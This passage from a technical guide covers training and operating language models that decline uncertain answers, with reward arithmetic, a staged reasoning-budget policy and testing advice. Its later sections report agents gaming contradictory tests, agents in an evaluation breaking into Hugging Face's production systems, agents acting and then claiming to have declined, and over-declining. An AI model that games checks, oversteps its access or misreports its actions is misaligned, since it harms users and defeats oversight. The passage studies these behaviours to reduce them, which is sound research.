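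Wu and colleagues first tried the more obvious approach of putting Kalai's instruction in the training prompts, with a random target each time, and rewarding the model accordingly. This failed because the model declined about equally often whatever the target, and too often even when the target was 0. Mohamadi and colleagues had argued that a small model lacks the capacity to handle every penalty, but their training prompts never stated the penalty, so their models had no way to adjust to it.

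*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a step in the training algorithm. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose eight of ten attempts are wrong and two decline. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, each decline is 0.8 above the average, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.4 gives 2. With a penalty of 9, the figures are 7.2 and 3.6, which also gives 2. The division removes the effect of the penalty's size whenever a group contains only two kinds of result, as most informative groups do. Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant without the division, which may help explain why their penalties had such distinct effects.

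Without the division, questions with high targets produce huge penalties that outweigh the rewards from other questions. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards for a given target by the same factor, which shrinks as training proceeds. For a target of 90%, the rewards for right and wrong answers start at 1 and −9 and end at 0.1 and −0.9, which leaves the threshold unchanged. A model with 4 billion parameters learned to adjust to the target in its prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined rose from 19% to 49%, and its selective accuracy rose from 68% to 81%. Restoring the division removed the effect of the target. One model can therefore be used with many different penalties, although this one fell short of the 90% target.

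### Collapse into declining

The version that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with λ = 20 needed 95% confidence to answer, and a model that starts out below that level on nearly every puzzle does best by declining them all. Once the model declines on every attempt in a group, the rewards are all equal and it learns nothing from them. The version trained with λ = 10 nearly got stuck the same way, declining about 90% of puzzles around step 80 of training, but the rate fell to about 40% by step 300. A surge in declining is therefore not necessarily a reason to stop the run. Developers could try starting with a low penalty and raising it as the model improves.

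A poor grader can cause a collapse even at a moderate penalty. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with fixed rules, the model declined about 96% of the questions and got the rest wrong, probably because fixed rules reject right answers that are worded unexpectedly. If a grader accepts only half of a model's right answers, a model that is right 80% of the time appears to be right 40% of the time, and at λ = 1 it learns to decline.

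After R-Tuning on factual questions, a model declined 91.3% of grade-school maths problems, although it had solved 83.0% of them before training. Many of the declines may have been sensible, because the training probably damaged the model's ability to do maths. Ordinary imitation training on the same material left a model that solved only 16.3% of the problems.

### Declining by the kind of question

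A model can also learn to recognise the kinds of question on which it usually fails without learning to tell which ones it can answer. A 30-billion-parameter model from He and colleagues, however, must have distinguished the problems it could solve. It solved 27% of the problems from a mathematics contest when it had to answer them all, but when it could decline, its selective accuracy met every target up to 90%.

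On SimpleQA, the model was right 8.3% of the time when it had to answer every question. With targets from 10% to 90%, its selective accuracy averaged only about 9%, judging by the published shortfalls. It avoided most of the losses by declining, but the answers it kept were hardly more accurate than a random selection. It had apparently learned that obscure factual questions are risky, but not how to identify which ones it could answer correctly.

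Wu and colleagues found a related problem in chains of thought. Some training algorithms include a critic, a network that predicts the model's eventual reward at each token. The critic's estimate dropped when the model reached a contradiction or resorted to guessing, but not at the earlier mistake that caused the contradiction. A rule for declining based on such cues will miss mistakes that never lead to a visible contradiction.

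Developers can measure selective accuracy within each kind of question. If it doesn't rise as the model declines more, the model is probably deciding when to decline based on the topic or wording.

### Length penalties

Many developers also deduct reward for long chains, which changes when declining pays. Suppose a question would take 30,000 tokens, the model has a 20% chance of solving it, and each thousand tokens costs 0.01. Even if the model declines whenever it fails, trying is worth

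0.2 × 1 − 30 × 0.01 = 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1

Declining immediately is worth 0, so the model learns to do that. If wrong answers carry no penalty, it learns to guess quickly instead.

Giving up is correct if 0.01 is the real cost of a thousand tokens, but a mistake if the developer chose that figure only to trim wordy answers to easy questions. Giving up can also stop the model from improving. With practice, its chance of success might have risen to 60%, which would make trying worth 0.3, but a model that never tries gets no practice.

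The option to decline partway through can make a difficult question worth starting. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and every 1,000 tokens subtract 0.01. Half of such questions are hopeless, the other half have a 40% chance of success, and the model can tell which kind it has after 5,000 tokens. If the question isn't hopeless, spending the remaining 25,000 tokens is worth 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. Starting is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.025, even though committing to all 30,000 tokens loses 0.1. To learn this, the model needs training attempts that stop at different points, including some in which it declines after a short trial.

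The logic puzzles provide some indirect evidence. Mohamadi and colleagues gave a reward of −1.5λ to any response longer than 4,096 tokens, a larger penalty than for a wrong answer. About 40% of responses exceeded the limit at first, but fewer than 1% did within 100 steps. Average length fell from over 3,000 tokens to between 1,200 and 2,200, with the shortest responses at the highest penalties. They interpret this as models learning to decline concisely when unsure. But the penalty for length rose with the penalty for errors, so the experiment can't show how many of the hard puzzles the models declined to avoid a wrong answer and how many they declined to avoid exceeding the limit.

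Gai and colleagues rewarded reasoning chains that reach the right answer late, which encourages the opposite behavior. A developer who combines that reward with a length penalty should check whether the model still attempts hard questions.

### Training or an outside rule

Training requires access to the model's weights, thousands of questions with known answers and a grader that recognises correct answers in any wording. An outside rule needs only a confidence signal and enough held-out questions to calibrate it, so it can work with a commercial model. The operator can also change the rule's threshold immediately, whereas a model trained for one fixed penalty must be retrained if the penalty changes.

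An outside rule, however, depends on the signal it receives. The stated confidence of Damani's ordinarily trained model ranked answers no better than chance, so no threshold could have made it useful. Training can improve the signal and change how the model uses its tokens before it answers.

He and colleagues compared the two approaches directly by testing their own model against RLCR with an outside threshold. On their usefulness score, where higher is better, their model scored 0.261 and RLCR scored 0.236 with 30 billion parameters. With 4 billion, the scores were 0.214 and 0.235. At equal coverage, the two larger models made about the same number of errors. The outside threshold was applied to the stated confidences without recalibrating them, so that approach could probably have done better.

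The two approaches combine well if the developer trains the model to state its confidence and the operator sets the threshold. Training the model to decline as well is riskier if the penalty varies between uses. A model trained for λ = 3 withholds an answer that has a 60% chance of being right. An operator whose penalty is 1 would gain 0.2 on average from that answer but never sees it. An outside rule can make a model more cautious but can't recover answers the model has withheld. The developer should therefore train for the lowest penalty the model will face and let stricter operators raise the threshold. The operator has to fit the calibration curve after training, because training changes both the confidence scores and the set of questions the model answers.

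## Writing and testing a reasoning-budget policy

An operator with a calibrated confidence signal can turn the stopping rule into a reasoning-budget policy, a short program that runs between the user and the model. The program runs the model's reasoning in stages and, after each one, returns an answer, declines or continues to the next stage, so only the questions likely to benefit from a long chain of thought get one.

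### The policy in pseudocode

The payoffs are easiest to set in money. Suppose a correct answer saves the user $2, a wrong one costs $6 to fix, and 1,000 tokens cost one cent. Dividing these amounts by $2 gives an error penalty (λ) of 3 and a token price of 0.005 per 1,000 tokens. The value of declining (d) is 0.

```
λ = 3,  d = 0,  price = 0.005 per 1,000 tokens
threshold = (d + λ) / (1 + λ)                 # 75%
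stages = 2,000, then 8,000, then 20,000 tokens

screen the question:
  if a rule forbids the answer:  refuse, and log a refusal
  if a needed fact is missing:   decline, and ask for it

for each stage:
  reason for up to that many tokens
  if the model reports a missing fact:  decline, and ask for it
  p     = calibrated chance that the current answer is right
  now   = (1 + λ) × p − λ
  later = expected payoff from going on − price of the tokens
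          (not available after the last stage)
  if later beats both now and d:   go on to the next stage
  else if p ≥ threshold:           answer
  else:                            decline, and give the reason
```

The comparison inside the loop is the optimal rule derived earlier from the payoffs, with estimates in place of exact values. When the budget ends, the policy can no longer put off the decision, so it answers if the model's confidence is at or above the threshold and declines otherwise. Budget forcing would extract an answer at that point regardless of confidence.

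"Later" is the hardest value to estimate. The operator runs held-out questions through every stage and works backwards. For questions that reach the second checkpoint with 50% to 60% confidence, for example, the operator averages the third-stage scores, including those for declines, and subtracts the price of the tokens. The estimates for the first checkpoint assume that the policy will follow the resulting rules at the second.

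The last stage will have the least data. When Carlon and colleagues ran Qwen3-14B on graduate-level science questions, only 18.7% of its chains were still running after 8,192 tokens. An operator who ran one chain for each of their 198 questions would have about 37 chains to calibrate a stage that began at that point.

### What declining should deliver

A policy that records why it declined can give the user more than "I don't know".

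| Reason for declining | What the user should get |
| --- | --- |
| A fact is missing | one question that names the fact |
| The budget ran out on promising work | the results so far, what remains to be done, and the price of continuing |
| More reasoning is unlikely to help | a referral to a person or tool, with a note of what the model tried |

On the question about sums of two squares, the model could give the count up to 400 and say that it hasn't checked the rest. It should leave out its guess at the total, because a user in a hurry may take it as the answer. The policy would then incur the error penalty on a question recorded as declined.

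These replies differ in value, so the policy can give each its own d. Suppose a user who supplies a missing fact gets a result worth 0.5 on average. With λ = 3, the answer threshold rises to 87.5%, so a model that is 80% sure should ask first. If only half the users reply, and the others get nothing, asking is worth 0.25 and the threshold falls to 81.3%. The operator can measure the reply rate.

### An invented example

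Suppose 100 questions go through the three stages, with these results:

| Stage | Questions | Tokens each | Answered | Accuracy | Declined | Total tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 2,000 | 50 | 96% | 10 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 40 | 8,000 more | 20 | 90% | 10 | 320,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 20,000 more | 4 | 85% | 6 | 200,000 |
| All | 100 | | 74 | 93.8% | 26 | 720,000 |

On average, the policy gives 69.4 right answers and 4.6 wrong ones. With λ = 3 and d = 0, it scores 69.4 − 3 × 4.6 = 55.6 before the deduction for tokens.

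If the operator forces an answer to the 26 declined questions and 25% of those answers are right, that adds 6.5 right answers and 19.5 wrong ones, and the score falls to 3.6. If errors carried no penalty, forcing answers would score higher than declining.

| Error penalty | Staged policy | With declined questions forced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| λ = 0 | 69.4 | 75.9 |
| λ = 1/3 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| λ = 1 | 64.8 | 51.8 |
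| λ = 3 | 55.6 | 3.6 |

The two are equal at λ = 1/3 because the one-shot threshold there is 25%, the accuracy of the forced answers.

At a deduction of 0.005 points per 1,000 tokens, computation lowers the score by 3.6 points, to 52.0. The third stage earns only 1.6 points, from 3.4 right answers and 0.6 wrong ones, and 1.0 point is deducted for its tokens. If the deduction rate doubled, that stage would lose 0.4 points overall, and the policy should decline all ten remaining questions at the second checkpoint. The second stage earns 12 points and would be worth running even at seven times the original rate.

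Giving all 100 questions the full 30,000 tokens would take 3 million tokens. The policy uses far fewer, but 300,000 tokens, or 42% of its total, go to questions that it eventually declines. The last six questions it declines account for 180,000 of those tokens. An operator who wants to save tokens should therefore look first for earlier signs that such questions are hopeless.

### When the budget runs out in current products

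Commercial services let customers adjust how much a model reasons. OpenAI offers effort levels from "none" to "max", although some models accept only part of the range. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes five levels as soft guidance, and Google Cloud lists up to four thinking levels for Gemini 3 models. Earlier Gemini models instead take a number of tokens, which Google Cloud calls a soft upper limit. None of these settings includes an error penalty, a value for declining or an answer threshold.

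Other settings limit the total work. Agents are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. For them, Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory token countdown, and Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a cap in dollars.

| Limit | What happens at the limit |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's cap on output tokens | The response ends with the status "incomplete". It may contain no visible text, but the customer still pays for the reasoning. |
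| Anthropic's cap on output tokens | The output stops, and the response gives "max_tokens" as the reason. |
| Anthropic's task budget | The model sees the countdown and should wrap up in time, but it can overrun. |
| Anthropic's session budget | The session pauses, keeps its work, and resumes if the customer raises or removes the cap. |

The policy should treat any response cut off by a token cap as unfinished, rather than as an answer or a decline, and then either run another stage or decline. Software that reads the text without checking the status could pass on half an answer or a blank. In *Regression bug in 2.5 family*, a user on Google's developer forum reported getting a blank after capping Gemini 2.5 Pro at 100 output tokens. That model is old, and Gemini 4 may behave differently.

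The documented remedies are to raise the cap or, in Anthropic's case, to lower the effort. These help if the model would have reached a good answer with more room. If it wouldn't have, the operator has to decline on the model's behalf.

The 2,000-token stage in the example suits a model the operator runs, where software can interrupt the reasoning and ask for a trial answer. It would not work as a cap on a commercial service. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first, and Anthropic accepts no task budget below 20,000. A customer can instead make each stage a complete request with a generous cap and a higher effort level than the last, and ask each time for an answer, a confidence level and any missing fact.

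That arrangement can add to the bill, because a new request may repeat earlier work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and GPT-6.1 Sol can reuse their reasoning from previous requests, which avoids some of the repetition. With Anthropic's models, changing the effort level discards the stored copy of the earlier conversation, so the service has to process that text again. The service can keep the stored copy by leaving the effort level unchanged and asking for harder thinking in the newest message. The operator should include the tokens for repeated reasoning and reprocessed text in the price of a stage.

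A tight budget can also cause declines unrelated to the question. Anthropic warns that a model shown a task budget that is far too small may not attempt the task, may reduce its scope, or may stop with a partial result. It suggests recording how many tokens typical tasks use with no budget, then starting with a budget near the 99th percentile of that usage. An operator who later lowers the budget should retest the policy, since the countdown of remaining tokens may itself reduce coverage.

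### Agents that act over many steps

An agent's payoffs change as it works, because its changes to files, bookings or accounts affect what the user is left with if it stops. The policy should therefore recalculate its threshold before each action that makes such a change. Tokens already spent still don't matter. In these invented cases, finishing the task correctly is always worth 1.

| Situation | Error penalty | Value of stopping | Confidence needed to act |
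| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing has changed yet | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| Four of five repairs are finished and saved | 3 | 0.6 | 90% |
| The old flight is cancelled, with no new booking | 3 | −2 | 25% |
| The next step deletes data that has no backup | 19 | 0 | 95% |

Saved work makes stopping more attractive, so the agent needs more confidence to risk the next step. But once it cancels the user's flight, stopping is so bad for the user that even an uncertain attempt to rebook is better. The agent therefore has to decide whether to go ahead before cancelling, while it can still check that a replacement is available and that enough budget remains to book it. If a spending cap paused the session between the two steps, the user would have no ticket.

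Many agents are bad at judging when to act and when to decline. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and file management. In each pair, the agent should carry out one version of the task but decline or ask about the other, which has a single change such as a missing detail, a failed tool or contradictory instructions. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should have declined.

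The agents were no more careful when their actions had consequences. They correctly declined 58.5% of tasks that would have changed something and 61.8% of tasks that were only requests for information. In 17.8% of the runs where they should have declined, they held back but didn't tell the user, so the user would not know anything was wrong. In another 2.6%, they acted and then said they had declined. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory.

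Better detection alone would not fix this. In tasks where the problem emerged during the work, 74% of failures happened after a tool had shown the agent the problem. A safer design puts the checkpoint in the software, which holds back every irreversible action until the policy approves it. The models in these tests date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### Handing back impossible tasks

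An agent that can't finish a task honestly may cheat if it has no way to hand the task back. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) recounts that some of their tasks were impossible as configured and that the agents looked for workarounds instead of reporting them. OpenAI's review listed four contributing patterns, including difficult tasks without a safe exit.

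In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this behaviour with programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. They took tasks from existing benchmarks and had a model alter the tests, either by changing one expected result or by adding a test that contradicts another. They instructed the agent to follow the written specification and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. GPT-5, for example, once wrote an object that counts as equal to any text, to satisfy two contradictory tests at once.

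Zhong and colleagues tested agents on 349 software repair tasks altered to have contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and o3 49%. When the agents could submit a set phrase to request human intervention and end the run, GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and o3's to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell slightly, so the agents probably handed back some tasks needlessly.

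The original instructions had already told the agents to stop, but the system kept reporting failed tests and accepting new submissions. The new phrase gave the agents a working way to exit. Some of the improvement may be mechanical, because an agent that leaves can no longer cheat. A fall in cheating also doesn't show that the agents understood what was wrong.

Gomez tested both points in August 2026 with eight newer models and nine programming problems that had solutions but faulty tests. Some agents had a tool for reporting the fault, some had a written policy against cheating, and some had both. Each arrangement had 360 runs.

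| Arrangement | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One sentence in the prompt against cheating | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Tool and policy | 5.3% |

Of the 154 reports, 153 named the actual fault. The agents with both the tool and the policy solved about as many problems as those with neither (52.5% and 50.6%), so they weren't reporting faults just to avoid the work. Across all the arrangements, agents raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44% of runs, but mentioned one in the submitted solution in only 12%. A dedicated place to report problems helps agents pass on what they have already noticed.

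Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more often with either the tool or the policy alone than with neither, and two Gemini models accounted for all the cheating that remained with both. The instructions told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the advice. The exact percentages may not carry over to other work because the experiment used only nine problems.

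An agent that has the option to decline may still cheat if other parts of its context suggest that cheating is acceptable. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents could report a faulty test throughout. Working alone, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases, so the effect doesn't occur in every model. Operators should test an agent with the instructions and shared records it will have in use, and should not tell it that passing an automatic check is enough.

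### Setting up the test

The operator should write down λ, d and the token price before seeing any results. In the invented example, forced answering scores higher when λ is below 1/3 and the staged policy scores higher when it is above, so anyone who set λ afterwards could choose which policy came out ahead. If users have different needs, the operator can name several values of λ in advance and report a score for each.

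The policy needs at least two baselines for comparison. The first answers every question, with stopping points tuned for that purpose. The second uses the same stopping points but declines when its final confidence is below the threshold. Comparing the policy with the second baseline shows whether planning the stages around declining helps, as it did in the four-check example. A policy with a negative score does worse than declining every question.

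Each rival policy should use the same average compute, which is 7,200 tokens per question in the example. The count should include the screen, the trial answers and any second model that reads the chain. Carlon and colleagues recommend reporting how many chains finish correctly before the deadline separately from the answers that software extracts from unfinished chains. Otherwise, a setting that only finishes sooner can appear to reason better.

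The test set should contain both answerable and unanswerable questions. Pairing an answerable question with an unanswerable version of it works especially well, because the two differ only in the feature that should change the decision. In *AgentAbstain*, a system that always acts or always declines scores 0 on pairs, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%.

Results for answerable and unanswerable questions belong in separate columns. Suppose a policy answers 70% of answerable questions, with 97% accuracy, and wrongly answers 10% of unanswerable ones. If 10 of every 100 questions are unanswerable, its selective accuracy is 95.5%. If 50 are, it drops to 84.9%, even though the policy hasn't changed. With separate results, an operator can estimate the policy's performance on a different mix of questions.

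The report should give coverage, selective accuracy and wrongful declines, which are declined questions that the system would have answered correctly. To find wrongful declines, the tester makes the system answer every declined question after the policy has decided, and leaves those answers out of the policy's score. In the example, 6.5 of the 26 declines are wrongful on average. This doesn't mean the policy is too cautious, because 25% accuracy on the declined questions is far below the 75% threshold.

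An average can still hide a group of questions that the policy should have answered. The 26 questions might consist of 6 with 85% accuracy and 20 with 7%. Answering those 6 would add 2.4 points at λ = 3. The tester should therefore split the declines by stage, topic and stated reason.

### How many answers are enough

Suppose an operator wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of the policy's answers are wrong. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of 59 right answers in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A test with 59 answers and no errors therefore supports the claim, but 58 answers would be too few. A test with one error needs 93 answers, and a test with two errors needs 124. The operator must fix the number of answers in advance.

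These are numbers of answers, not questions, so a test of a policy with 74% coverage needs about 80 questions to get 59 answers. The questions must be an independent sample of those the policy will face, so 59 versions of one question would not be enough. Supporting a separate claim about the third stage would take nearly 1,500 questions, because the policy answers only 4 in 100 there. At λ = 3, however, answering is better than declining as long as the error rate is below 25%, and 11 answers without an error are enough to support the claim that it is.

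The guarantee no longer holds if an operator chooses among many thresholds using the same data. If an operator tries 20 thresholds, each with a true error rate of 5%, and keeps any that passes the 59-answer test, the chance of at least one false pass could be as high as 63%. The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of questions and test it once on another. If there is no second set, the operator can divide the 5% allowance for a false pass among the 20 thresholds, which raises the requirement to 117 answers without an error.

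Checking results as they arrive and stopping at the first success causes the same problem. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) avoids it with a test by betting, the approach CITE uses for votes.

For the 5% claim, the tester could start with a stake of 1 and bet half of it on each answer being right, at odds that would be fair if the error rate were exactly 5%. Each right answer multiplies the stake by 1.026, and each wrong one halves it. The tester can make the claim as soon as the stake reaches 20, which takes 116 answers if there are no errors and about 27 more for each error. This method needs more answers than the fixed test, but the tester can check the stake after every answer and doesn't have to start again after a mistake.

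### How failure shows in use

Once the policy is running, the operator can see its coverage but not its accuracy. To estimate accuracy, people check a small random sample of the answers. The system also generates hidden answers to a small random sample of the declined questions, and people check those too. If the system receives 1,000 questions a day and declines 26% of them, sampling one in twenty declined questions would give about 90 hidden answers to check each week.

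| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage falls, and most hidden answers are right | over-declining | refit the confidence curves and check whether the token budget is too small |
| Coverage holds, but checked answers get worse | new kinds of question, or a changed model | raise the threshold until new curves are ready |
| More questions reach the last stage | harder questions or longer chains | check whether that stage still earns more than its tokens cost |
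| The model asks for facts that the user gave | a faulty screen | test the screen on complete questions |
| More responses hit the token cap | a cap too low for the effort level | raise the cap or lower the effort |

Over-declining is easy to miss because it produces no visible mistakes, and selective accuracy (accuracy on the questions the model answers) may even rise. Users may rephrase the same question several times or stop asking. Testers can check for over-declining directly by scoring the answers the model withheld, although a model trained to decline may need a separate prompt that requires a best guess.

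A change in the questions can do more damage. If a company launches a product that the model has no information about, the model may assign its answers the same confidence as before even though far fewer are right. Overall accuracy may barely change if most questions are still about older products, so the operator should check new topics separately. The policy can refer the new questions to a person until the curves include them.

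Model updates need a fresh test even if the questions stay the same, because the old confidence curves may not fit the new version. Zhou and colleagues propose a method that compares the accuracy of two versions and reports whether the new one is better, worse or within a set tolerance. A language model judge predicts the results, and people label selected questions until the evidence is clear.

It deliberately gives people some questions on which the judge is confident. A method that labels mainly the doubtful cases can take far longer to reach a verdict, because it has to allow for the judge being confidently wrong. Similarly, if people doing routine checks of a stopping policy review only the answers near the threshold, they will miss the errors that the model makes with 99% confidence.
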